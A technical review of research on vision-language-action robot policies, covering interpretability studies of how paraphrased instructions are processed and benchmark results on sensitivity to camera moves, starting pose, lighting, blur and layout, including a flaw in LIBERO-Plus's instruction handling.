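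A VLA splits the image and the instruction into tokens, which pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In many VLAs, a VLM processes the image and the words, and a smaller network, the action expert, uses the VLM's activations to produce the movement. Such a VLA could lose the meaning of a paraphrased instruction in the VLM, in the action expert, or when activations pass from one to the other.

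### Reading the request out of the network

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as the name of the requested object, from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers train the probe on some examples and test it on others, without changing the model. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the label in an easily extracted form.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues found that robots asked for a different object usually still reached for the original one. They then probed π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 for the object named in the request, using 60 combinations of scene and request from LIBERO-Object and 36 from a real robot. The probes identified the object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning, so the networks still contained information about which object was requested when the arm reached for the wrong one.

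This was an easy test, though. All the requests had the form "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", with only the object's name changing, and the probe read the activations of the instruction's own tokens. The probe could have succeeded by recognising the word "milk", even if the network had never linked that word to the carton on the table. The test also provides little evidence about paraphrases, which would require training the probe on "stove" and testing it on "cooktop".

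*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five VLAs: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. A linear probe on the late layers of each model identified the category of prompt with over 99% accuracy. The categories included correct, empty and negated instructions, which differ enough in wording that a probe can separate them without using their meaning. A classifier using π0.5's activations was less accurate at identifying the task itself, reaching at most 76.4% in the VLM and 66.4% in the action expert.

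Information in the prompt can also have no effect on what the robot does. When π0.5 was told not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts, compared with 26 of 30 under the ordinary instruction.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They trained policies on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each with its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. In 99% of the swapped rollouts, π0 went for the bowl that matched the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. A training method that discourages this shortcut reduced the rate to 0%, yet linear probes could still read the task from the image features. The policy had stopped relying on information that was still there, so finding information with a probe doesn't show that a policy uses it.

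### Matching a paraphrase's movements to a task

The studies above changed the requested object, the type of prompt or the camera angle. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) instead tested paraphrases. They used LIBERO-Goal, where the same opening image fits all ten tasks, and wrote one paraphrase per task, such as "switch the stove on" for "turn on the stove".

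They gave each policy 100 opening images and recorded the action chunk it produced for every canonical instruction and every paraphrase. They then checked which canonical instruction had produced the most similar actions from the same image. For two action chunks $a$ and $b$, the distance is

$$D(a,b)=\lVert\bar a-\bar b\rVert,\qquad \bar a=\frac{a-\mu}{\lVert a-\mu\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the average action chunk in a reference set. Subtracting it removes what all the movements have in common, and the division removes differences in overall size. A paraphrase counts as matched if its actions are closest to those for its own task. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

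The table also shows how often each policy completed the tasks, in 100 rollouts per wording.

| Model | Paraphrases matched to the right task | Success, canonical wording | Success, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.1% | 96% | 90% |
| VLA-Adapter | 67.5% | 94% | 56% |
| SmolVLA | 51.6% | 92% | 7% |

Yin and Zhang conclude that the models still register which task was requested even when the robot fails. All three results are far above chance, so paraphrasing can't have erased the meaning completely. But the matching scores cover all the paraphrases, including those that worked. VLA-Adapter matched in 67.5% of cases and completed the task in 56%, and the matches may mostly be the cases it completed. If so, many of its failures could have begun with movements for a different task, as expected if the model had misunderstood the sentence.

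The gap is too large for that explanation in SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters. About half its opening movements were closest to the right task, but it completed only 7% of the rollouts. A movement can be the closest of ten options and still be too inaccurate to pick up a bowl. Naming a different task changed SmolVLA's actions only 1.9 times as much as paraphrasing the instruction did, compared with 4.1 times for π0.5.

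### Swapping activations between two runs

To test whether activations affect behaviour, researchers can record them in one run and insert them into another at a chosen layer. The rest of the network then computes from the inserted values. Everything else is the same, so any change in the robot's movement must come from the swap.

Yin and Zhang did this with VLA-Adapter, in which a barely modified VLM called Qwen passes its activations to a separate action network of 24 blocks. They ran a canonical instruction and its paraphrase under identical conditions. Just before the last block of the paraphrase run, they replaced the features that carried the instruction with those from the canonical run. The image features and the robot's proprioception stayed as they were. They measured how much of the difference in movement disappeared:

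$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{d(a_{\text{swap}},a_{\text{canonical}})}{d(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{canonical}})}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between two sets of predicted actions. Recovery is 100% if the swap makes the actions identical to those for the canonical instruction, and 0% if it brings them no closer. VLA-Adapter's recovery was 96.8%, and its success rate on paraphrases rose from 60% to 96%. The paper gives no episode count with these success rates. Inserting features from another task moved the actions towards that task.

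The swap shows that VLA-Adapter's action network gets the task from these features and can perform it when they are familiar. But the inserted features came from a run with the canonical instruction, so they would have corrected the movement even if the VLM had extracted no meaning from the paraphrase. The swap therefore can't prove that the paraphrase's meaning survived in the VLM, although Yin and Zhang say it does.

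Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They used eight of the ten tasks to identify 32 directions in which the features for paraphrases consistently differed from those for canonical instructions. They then removed the components along these directions from the features of the other two tasks, and repeated this with different pairs of tasks left out. The average difference in movement between a paraphrase and its canonical instruction fell from 0.436 to 0.228, while removing 32 random directions left it at 0.439. Successes in 20 rollouts rose from 11 to 18.

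This time nothing came from a canonical run of the task being tested, so the paraphrase's own features must have contained enough information to identify the task. A shift common to many rewordings had kept the action network from using that information. There were few rollouts, but this is the most direct evidence here that a policy can keep the meaning of a paraphrase and still fail on it.

The camera image contributes to the shift because Qwen processes it together with the words. When Yin and Zhang gave Qwen the same dummy picture every time, while VLA-Adapter still received the real one through its main visual path, success on the 4,092 LIBERO-Para instructions rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. Using an ordinary photograph instead of the dummy picture raised success by only about seven points.

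### Restoring a missing goal

In the other two models, no single swap came close to repairing the movement. Swapping at the best layer recovered 31.3% of the difference in π0.5 and 10.5% in SmolVLA. Yin and Zhang infer that these models spread the task over many layers.

Grant and colleagues got a much larger effect from a change at one layer. They replaced the instruction with function words that named no task, then edited the VLM's activations using ones recorded with the true instruction. In the table, "best edit" is the most successful editing method for each model. The random edits changed the activations by the same amount in an arbitrary direction.

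| Model | Function words only | True instruction | Best edit | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 of 150 | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 | 6 of 150 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 150 |
| X-VLA | 2 of 90 | 86 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 3 of 90 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

These results show more than a probe could, because in four of the five models, the activations for the instruction were enough to make the robot do the task. For π0.5, edits at layers 9 and 13 of the VLM failed but later edits at layers 2 and 5 worked, so the model apparently processes the instruction in its early layers.

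The two sets of results for π0.5 and SmolVLA probably differ because the researchers changed different things. Grant and colleagues edited the running state of the VLM, which later layers build on. Yin and Zhang replaced only the vectors that other tokens read at one layer. π0.5's action expert reads from the VLM at all 18 layers, so the other 17 still supplied the paraphrase. Yin and Zhang's low recovery rates therefore don't rule out a simple, shared signal for the task.

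Grant and colleagues tested what happens when the instruction is missing, mostly in LIBERO-Goal's shared scene. They didn't test whether such an edit could override a conflicting instruction, or whether a paraphrase produces the same activations.

They also inserted recorded activations into the last two layers of π0.5's action expert. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm moved more like it had in the recorded task than in the task it had been given. They conclude that the VLM determines the goal and the expert carries out movements tied to fixed positions. But the robot's movement is calculated directly from the expert's last layer, so inserting recorded activations there nearly replays the recorded movement. A high rate was therefore to be expected and is weak evidence of how the expert normally produces movements.

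### When the scene already identifies the task

Grant and colleagues describe behaviour as largely unaffected by the prompt, but their figures show that this is true only for some models and tasks. Each cell gives the success rate with the correct prompt, followed by the rate with an empty prompt.

| Model | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
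| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | – |

Without an instruction, the models with results for both suites did much better on LIBERO-Object than on LIBERO-Goal, as in Fang and colleagues' tests. The pattern was the same with wrong prompts. When the prompt named the wrong object, GR00T N1.5 still completed the original task in 50.0% of rollouts on LIBERO-Object and in none on LIBERO-Goal.

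SmolVLA is the exception. On LIBERO-Object, it failed all 500 rollouts with an empty prompt. In a smaller test, it failed all 12 rollouts with an empty, one-token or irrelevant prompt and succeeded in 11 of 12 with the true instruction. It had evidently learned to depend on the instruction, even though the scene contained the same clues that made the instruction unnecessary for the other models.

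SmolVLA's design can't be the whole reason. Another copy, trained on the MetaWorld simulator, scored 85.0% on easy tasks with the correct prompt and 82.0% with an empty one. On hard tasks, which are harder to identify from the scene, an empty prompt lowered its score from 62.0% to 41.0%. The two copies have the same basic architecture, so the difference between them probably comes from their training.

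The copies of SmolVLA trained on LIBERO also show that a policy can need the instruction and still handle language poorly. Yin and Zhang's copy carried out only 4.5% of the LIBERO-Para instructions, by far the lowest score of their three models. A policy that depends heavily on the exact words it learned may have nothing else to rely on when those words change.

### How far a changed instruction reaches

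A changed instruction could lose its influence gradually between the VLM's first layers and the robot's movement. Jiang, Cao and colleagues traced that influence through the action network with a method they call an action lens. A policy's final stage converts the last layer's activations into movements. The action lens also applies this stage to earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of the movement the network has computed so far.

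One experiment used a single successful LIBERO-Object rollout from each of four models. At every point where the policy had planned new actions, the calculation was repeated with a different instruction but the same image, robot state and random noise. Random sentences generally changed the intermediate predictions most. Asking for another object in the scene changed them less, and naming an object that wasn't there changed them least. The new request therefore did affect the calculation of the movement. The experiment measured only the size of the change, so the prediction may not have moved towards the requested object. One rollout per model is also very little data.

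Jiang, Cao and colleagues also estimated how much of the information entering the action network came from the instruction's tokens. Transformers pass information between tokens through attention, in which each token takes a weighted mix of the others. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6–27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots. They describe this contribution as weak.

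But these shares are a poor guide to how much a policy needs its instruction. On LIBERO, where the share hardly varied, replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success by 15% on the Long suite and 88% on the Goal suite. In RoboTwin's standard setting, the same replacement reduced success by 33%, about as much as on LIBERO-Object, although the instruction's share was roughly 15 times smaller. An instruction has far fewer tokens than the camera images, and a single noun can determine where the arm should go.

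### Blocking attention

Attention blocking measures the effect of information instead of its amount. At one layer, researchers stop the action tokens from attending to a single source, such as the image or the instruction, and see what changes. Gerigk and colleagues used it on policies in their swapped-camera test. For the activations $h$ in a swapped case, they calculated

$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

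where $c_{\text{task}}$ is the average activation in training for the task in the instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the average for the task that went with the camera angle. If $m$ is positive, the activations are closer to those for the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, models with a higher $m$ also took the shortcut more often, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The measure therefore tracks what the robots do.

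They then blocked each source at each layer of π0, SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1, a variant with an older VLM. In all three models, the image pushed the activations towards the wrong task in the early layers. In later layers, attention to the instruction and to other action tokens could move them back towards the right one. This correction worked best in SmolVLA and was weak, or even in the wrong direction, in the models that relied on the shortcut.

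In Gerigk and colleagues' main LIBERO test, SmolVLA never took the shortcut, but with the largest difference in camera angle it still completed only 10% of the swapped rollouts. It could avoid the wrong bowl but still fail to pick up the right one. Increasing the influence of language isn't always enough to prevent the shortcut. In a further experiment, they penalised π0's attention to the image during training until, by their measure, language accounted for over 90% of the influence on the choice of task, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped rollouts.

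### Where the fault lies

All four studies found traces of the instruction, or of a change in it, well past the point where the words enter the network, so the model probably doesn't lose the instruction completely in most of these failures.

The studies disagree about what goes wrong next. Yin and Zhang attribute the failure to both the VLM, which shifts the features when it processes words and image together, and the action network, which can't handle the shift. Grant and colleagues place the fault in the action pathway because their probes could still recover the prompt, but this doesn't show that the VLM had connected the words with the right object. Gerigk and colleagues find that the image causes errors in the early layers, which later layers correct in some models but not others.

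Jiang, Cao and colleagues point to fine-tuning. In π0.5's original VLM, the activations for instructions grouped mainly by the requested object, but after fine-tuning, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. The researchers don't claim that this change causes the failures, and it can't explain trouble with paraphrases in general. SmolVLA did worst on reworded instructions, even though its VLM stays frozen during training and so can't have lost language ability through fine-tuning.

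Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. When a policy is asked for butter but reaches for the soup, a familiar scene conflicts with a clear request. There is no such conflict when a policy fails on a paraphrase in LIBERO-Goal. The fault may well lie in a different part of the model in each case, and this may also vary from model to model.

When VLA-Adapter's instructions were paraphrased, the VLM's features still contained enough to identify the task. The evidence suggests that they were in a form the action network hadn't learned to use, because it had trained on only one wording per task. It is still unclear where π0.5 loses the meaning of a paraphrase. It completed 90% of the ten paraphrased tasks, which left few failures to examine, and none of the ten paraphrases caused as much trouble as "hot plate". Repeating the matching test on wordings that reliably make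 π0.5 fail would show whether its first movements still resemble those for the right task.

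## Sensitivity to camera view, image quality and starting position

The camera picture and the arm's starting position can also change while the task stays the same. A policy goes wrong on a slightly blurred picture and on one from a bumped camera for different reasons, though both may look equally harmless to a person.

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. This softens the edges of a carrot but leaves its centre in the same place in the picture, so a policy that still recognises the carrot can still reach for the right place. The policy fails when the blur hides something it needs, such as the narrow gap between the carrot and a cup. Moving the camera keeps the picture as sharp as before but changes which place on the table each pixel shows. A policy that has learned to match positions in the picture with movements will then make the movement that suited the old view.

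### How far off the gripper can be

Suppose a camera looks at the middle of a table from 1 m away. The gripper opens to 8 cm and the carrot is 3 cm wide, so the gripper can be off by 2.5 cm to either side and still close on it. Now someone moves the camera, and the policy goes on converting pixels into table positions as before. Its error $e$ depends on the kind of move:

$$e_{\text{turn}}=d\tan\theta,\qquad e_{\text{back}}=r\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right),\qquad e_{\text{orbit}}=2r\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

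Here $d$ is the camera's distance from the table, $\theta$ is the angle of the move, and $r$ is how far the carrot lies from the middle of the view. In the first formula, the camera stays in place and turns sideways, with the carrot in the middle. In the second, it moves straight back to $k$ times its old distance. In the third, it moves around the table while staying aimed at the middle, which changes the picture the same way as rotating the table.

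| Camera move | Carrot's place | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Turns by 1° | Middle of the view | 1.7 cm |
| Turns by 2° | Middle of the view | 3.5 cm |
| Turns by 10° | Middle of the view | 17.6 cm |
| Moves back by a quarter | 20 cm to the side | 4.0 cm |
| Moves back to twice the distance | 20 cm to the side | 10.0 cm |
| Goes 15° around the table | 20 cm from the middle | 5.2 cm |
| Goes 75° around the table | 20 cm from the middle | 24.4 cm |

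The gripper misses the carrot once the camera has turned by about 1.4°. A 2° turn shifts the carrot by only eight pixels in an image that is 224 pixels wide and covers a metre of table.

These errors apply to Instruct2Act's fixed formula, but each new picture a VLA receives usually shows its gripper. If the camera turns, the gripper and the carrot shift together in the picture, so a policy that steers by the gap between them can still close it because the gap looks nearly the same. If the camera moves a quarter farther away, a 20 cm gap looks like 16 cm, and the policy's movement will be too short.

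In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that when the camera was moved, the first movement a policy planned was within 1° to 4° of the right direction, but its length was off by 17% to 28%. On a 30 cm reach, that is an error of 5 to 8 cm.

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether restoring the familiar view would let the policies do the tasks. Using the simulator's exact depths and camera positions, they redrew each picture as the old camera would have seen it. With a moved camera, this raised OpenVLA-OFT's success from 79.7% to 90.4% on LIBERO-Goal tasks and from 35.3% to 76.1% on LIBERO-Long. A real camera doesn't supply exact depths, but when they estimated depth from the picture itself, filled the gaps from one old photograph and drew the arm from its joint readings, success was still 91.4% on LIBERO-Goal and 72.3% on LIBERO-Long. The robot therefore still had access to most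 of the information the policy needed.

### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO-Plus is the most widely used test of such changes. Fei and colleagues released it in October 2025 and presented it at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2026. They used a program to generate 14,000 variants of the 40 tasks in LIBERO's Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites, with 500 variants per suite for each of seven kinds of change. They then removed the variants that all or most of their models solved and balanced the rest, which left 10,030.

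| Kind | What changes | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance (1.01 to 2 times the original), position around the scene (15° to 75°) or aim (2° to 10°) | 1,599 |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles at the start, by 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,550 |
| Language | A language model rewrites the instruction | 1,537 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of the walls, floor or work surface | 1,076 |
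| Sensor noise | Motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog or a view through rough glass | 1,601 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a new position and angle for the target | 1,525 |

"Sensor noise" is a loose name, since all five types blur or veil the picture and none adds random specks to it.

Fei and colleagues set the difficulty level of each variant by running four models on it and counting how many succeeded. A variant is level 1 if all four succeeded and level 5 if none did. The levels therefore don't measure the size of a change. A small turn of the camera that makes all four models fail gets a higher level than a large one that makes only two fail.

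They tested ten models, including three versions of OpenVLA-OFT. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with extra training by trial and error, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that produces compressed action tokens. NORA and WorldVLA are other VLAs. The table gives the models' published success rates in percent.

| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Starting pose | Language | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
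| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 65.1 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 68.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four suites | 97.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 55.2 | 31.2 | 77.6 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 68.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 69.9 |
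| NORA | 87.9 | 2.2 | 37.0 | 65.1 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 12.8 | 62.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 | 31.9 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.1 | 27.9 | 41.6 | 43.7 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 38.0 |

Averaged over the ten models, the success rate was 26% with a changed camera, 27% with a changed starting pose, 49% with sensor noise, and between 58% and 72% for the other four kinds of change. Fei and colleagues conclude that VLAs are most vulnerable to changes in viewpoint and starting pose and are much less affected by changes in light and background.

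### A fault in the instructions

Those scores also measure the effect of unintended changes to the instructions. *Flex-π* (2026) reports that, for every kind of change except language, the released code took the robot's instruction from the variant's file name. The policy therefore received the usual instruction followed by stray labels, such as those for the camera's viewpoint and the starting state. LIBERO-PRO's code had a similar fault.

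Lyu and colleagues could reproduce the published results with the original instructions. They then ran all 1,599 camera variants with clean ones.

| Model | Camera, published | Camera, clean instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 62.5% |
| π0 | 13.8% | 68.0% |

π0 gained 54 points once the labels were gone. Most of what had looked like extreme sensitivity to the camera was sensitivity to a few meaningless words at the end of a sentence. The labels hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT, perhaps because it makes so little use of the instruction.

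The grading has the same problem. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 were among the four models used to set the levels, so by definition they failed every level 5 variant. With clean instructions, OpenVLA-OFT solved 22.0% of the level 5 camera variants and π0 solved 48.3%. Luck on a second attempt may explain some of this, but π0's gain of 48 points is too large for luck alone.

The best corrected figures for all seven kinds of change are for π0.5, which Fei and colleagues didn't test. *Flex-π* reports that its success rate was 76.0% with a changed camera and 75.9% with a changed starting pose. It scored 85.8% for language, 86.6% for layout and 88.9% for sensor noise. Its scores for background (95.9%) and light (96.9%) were within about a point of its score on unaltered tasks. Lyu and colleagues independently got 76.5% for the camera.

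Camera and starting pose are still the most damaging changes, but they lower π0.5's score by about 21 points, compared with a published average drop of 70 or more. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the clean instructions and how much from a better model. Results in newer papers also can't be compared directly with the old table. *GenPA* (2026), which also removed the labels, warns that published LIBERO-Plus scores don't share one protocol, because papers don't all record how they handled the instructions.

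### Which camera moves do the most harm?

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) gives separate results for LIBERO-Plus's three types of camera change. A policy trained on a single view scored 91.1% with the camera in its usual place, but 45.7% when the camera's aim changed, 13.2% when it moved around the scene, and 1.1% when it moved further away.

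Doubling the camera's distance did more harm than turning it 10°. This fits a policy that steers by the gap between gripper and object, because moving the camera back makes that gap look smaller, while turning it mostly doesn't. If the policy had used a fixed relation between pixels and places, the turn should have done more harm. This is only a plausible reading, because the stray labels may have lowered all three scores and the size of the camera moves differs between types.

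Changing the lens also changes how large objects look. Lyu and colleagues kept the camera in place but narrowed its field of view from 45° to 35°, which makes everything look 31% larger, or widened it to 55°, which makes everything look 20% smaller. With these changes, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 each succeeded in 82.4% of rollouts, and π0 in 53.2%. The tests also used reworded instructions, so some of the failures may come from the wording.

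The researchers also tested camera moves of different sizes around the table in LIBERO-Long. The largest moves shifted the camera up to 60° around the table and up to 15 cm nearer or further away. Each figure is the success rate over 500 rollouts, again with reworded instructions.

| Model | Small move | Medium move | Large move |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.4% | 55.6% | 9.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6% | 9.6% | 11.0% |
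| π0 | 66.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The gap between OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 grows from six points after a small camera move to 46 points after a medium one. After the largest move, all three policies almost always fail. An average over many camera positions, such as π0.5's 76% on LIBERO-Plus, therefore depends heavily on how many large moves the test includes.

### Starting from an unfamiliar pose

Changing the starting pose moves only the arm, leaving the camera and the carrot where they were. Fei and colleagues give the size of the change as 0.1 to 0.5 without a unit. If they mean radians and the gripper is half a metre from the base joint, turning that joint by 0.1 moves the gripper 5 cm, and turning it by 0.5 moves it 25 cm.

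Many VLAs output movements relative to the gripper's current position. If a policy has memorised a series of such movements from one starting point, starting 5 cm away shifts the grasp by 5 cm. To avoid this, the policy has to compare the gripper's position with the object's and correct the difference. LIBERO's demonstrations all begin from nearly the same pose, so they contain few examples of such corrections. A changed starting pose therefore puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation from the first step, before any errors have accumulated.

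In the failures that Fei and colleagues picked out as typical, the arm's path and final position were both off target, which matches this description. Selected cases can't show how common the pattern is. But π0.5 still succeeded three times in four, so it can't be replaying a fixed series of movements most of the time. This agrees with the finding that it follows an object moved by 10 cm.

### Why light and background matter less

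VLAs may tolerate new lighting because it changes little in what the policy receives. A post on the Menlo forum, *Why VLAs are so viewpoint brittle?*, compares four image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. Each encoder divides the picture into a 16 × 16 grid and produces a set of numbers for each square. The post measures how much a square's numbers change, on a scale where 0 means no change.

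| Encoder | Objects moved | Camera moved | Both moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, used in π0 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| SigLIP2, used in GR00T N1 models | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2, one of two in OpenVLA | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| CLIP | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Making the picture 10% brighter changed SigLIP's description of it by only 0.05 and DINOv2's by only 0.001. Moving only the camera had nearly as much effect as moving both the camera and the objects.

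The comparison exaggerates the harm, though. After a camera move, each square contains a different part of the scene, so its description should change. A policy could still work if it recognised the same objects in their new squares. The 10% change in brightness is also mild compared with the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus, which can also turn the light red or move the shadows.

Lighting changes hurt some policies. On the light variants, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 8.1%, and NORA's fell from 87.9% to 45.7%. Neither policy uses a wrist camera.

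### Wrist cameras and joint readings

Most of the VLAs that cope well in these tests use two cameras, a third-person camera beside or in front of the table and a wrist camera that moves with the gripper. When the third-person camera gets knocked out of place, the wrist camera keeps its position relative to the fingers. It can therefore still guide the last few centimetres of a grasp, though it helps little in finding a carrot at the far end of the table.

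In the published LIBERO-Plus scores, OpenVLA-OFT handled changed camera input better with a wrist camera than without one. Its success rate was 56.4% with the wrist camera and 10.4% without it when the camera view changed, 75.8% and 49.9% with sensor noise, and 88.7% and 76.8% when the lighting changed. Fei and colleagues also replaced the third-person image with a black one, and three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. With the wrist image black too, success fell almost to zero.

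A wrist camera doesn't help with every kind of change. When the starting pose changed, OpenVLA-OFT did slightly worse with a wrist camera (31.9%) than without one (38.7%), probably because the camera moves with the arm, so its first pictures are unfamiliar too. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a later benchmark with eight evaluation tasks, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 58.9% under a range of changes with the wrist camera and 53.8% without it, each about 60% of that version's success rate on unaltered tasks. In the benchmark's observation category, the version without a wrist camera did better, at 67.6% against 46.3%. This may be because an extra camera is another input that can go wrong, but the category scores can't confirm it.

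Lyu and colleagues ran a control that shows how differently policies use the third-person image. They gave each policy an old photograph taken from the original camera position, with the objects in a slightly different starting arrangement. They updated only the arm in the photograph, drawing it from the joint readings. The wrist camera worked as usual.

| Model | Live picture, moved camera | Old photograph, original position |
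|---|---|---|
| π0 | 68.0% | 87.0% |
| π0.5 | 76.5% | 82.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 62.5% | 52.8% |

π0 and π0.5 did better with an outdated picture from the familiar position than with a current one from a new position. They evidently needed the third-person picture mainly to get the arm to roughly the right area, and the wrist camera could do the rest. This works because LIBERO places its objects in nearly the same spots each time. OpenVLA-OFT relied more on the live picture, above all on LIBERO-Object, where the old photograph cut its success from 45.7% to 12.6%.

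Proprioception gives the policy its gripper's position without a camera, so blur and bad light don't affect the readings. But the policy has no simple way to detect a wrong reading, and such errors can be as harmful as a moved camera. When Chen and colleagues added noise to GR00T N1.7's gripper-position readings, its success rate fell from 59.5% at the mildest setting to 16.5% at the strongest.

### Tests on a real robot

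All these results come from simulators, but Fei and colleagues also tested a real robot on picking up cookies under six of their seven kinds of change, each at three strengths.

| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 66.7% |
| Background | 60% | 20% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Camera | 40% | 40% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Layout | 60% | 20% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Sensor noise | 60% | 40% | 0% | 33.3% |
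| Starting pose | 60% | 40% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Language | 60% | 40% | 40% | 46.7% |

They left out lighting and gave no trial counts. Every success rate at a single strength is a multiple of 20%, which suggests five attempts per cell and 15 per average. If so, the largest drop is from ten successes in 15 attempts to four, and even that isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The kinds of change differ from one another by at most three successes.

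The test therefore can't show whether the simulator ranks the changes correctly. It does suggest a difference in the effect of background, which was among the most harmful changes on the real robot and the least harmful in simulation. Fei and colleagues note that the robot had trouble when different cookies or arrangements looked alike, a problem the simulated tasks may not reproduce. They also call the effects of language and starting pose minimal, although their table shows losses of 20 and 27 points.

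### When is a change still small?

A perturbation can be large even if it preserves the goal. One way to judge its size is to ask whether a person could do the task from the same pictures. Someone steering the arm by remote control would hardly notice a camera turned by 2°. If the camera were moved 60° further around the table, they would be clumsy at first but would adjust, because they could see the gripper next to the carrot. By this standard, the starting poses and nearly all the camera changes are fair tests.

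The strongest blur in LIBERO-Plus is harder to defend as a fair test. Its defocus has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, which spreads each point over almost a fifth of the width of a 224-pixel-wide picture. A person might not be able to tell the butter from the cream cheese in such a picture, so a policy that fails may lack the information it needs.

In practice, a knock can turn a camera by a few degrees or push it back a few centimetres, and a technician may refit it slightly differently after cleaning. Moving a camera to twice the distance, or 75° around the table, amounts to a new installation, and a factory would expect to recalibrate or retrain afterwards. In a home, however, large changes of view are common, because people move furniture and a mobile robot may stop in a different place each time.

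How much the starting pose varies also depends on the setting. A factory arm normally returns to the same position after each task, so it would start elsewhere mainly after an interruption. A household robot doing several tasks in a row will often start each one wherever the last one ended. Evening light and a new tablecloth are more common in homes than thick fog, although steam or a greasy lens could have a similar effect to fog.

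Outside a laboratory, several of these changes may occur at once. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, with 2,000 rollouts each. The model succeeded in 57.3% of rollouts when only the camera was moved and 85.8% when only the background was changed. If the two effects were independent, about half the rollouts with both changes would have succeeded, but only 37.7% did, so the new background did more harm when the camera had also moved. With a moved camera and a new starting pose together, success was 19.1%.

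## How sensitivity is scored

Most sensitivity scores compare success rates before and after a change, either as a drop in percentage points or as retention, the share of the original success rate that remains. The two measures can rank the same models differently, as they did for VIMA and Instruct2Act. In tests by Chen and colleagues, UniVLA's success rate fell by 39.3 points and AVA-VLA's fell by 45.3. But UniVLA started with a lower success rate, so it kept only 50.2% of it, while AVA-VLA kept 52.3%.

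Both scores are usually averages over many kinds of change, so they depend on which kinds are included. Chen and colleagues give 22 kinds of change equal weight. Ten of them alter the camera image and two alter the scene, so image changes have five times the weight of scene changes in the overall score. They also average over three strengths. π0.5 kept 34.4% of its success under motion blur, which is the average of 67.0% under mild blur, 35.6% under medium and 0.5% under strong.

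A drop in success rate also hides rollouts that went from failure to success. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA twice on the same 250 starting layouts, once with the canonical instruction and once with a method that mixes in paraphrases. Success fell by 16.8 percentage points, but the outcome changed on 28% of the layouts, with 56 going from success to failure and 14 from failure to success.

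### Comparing actions instead of outcomes

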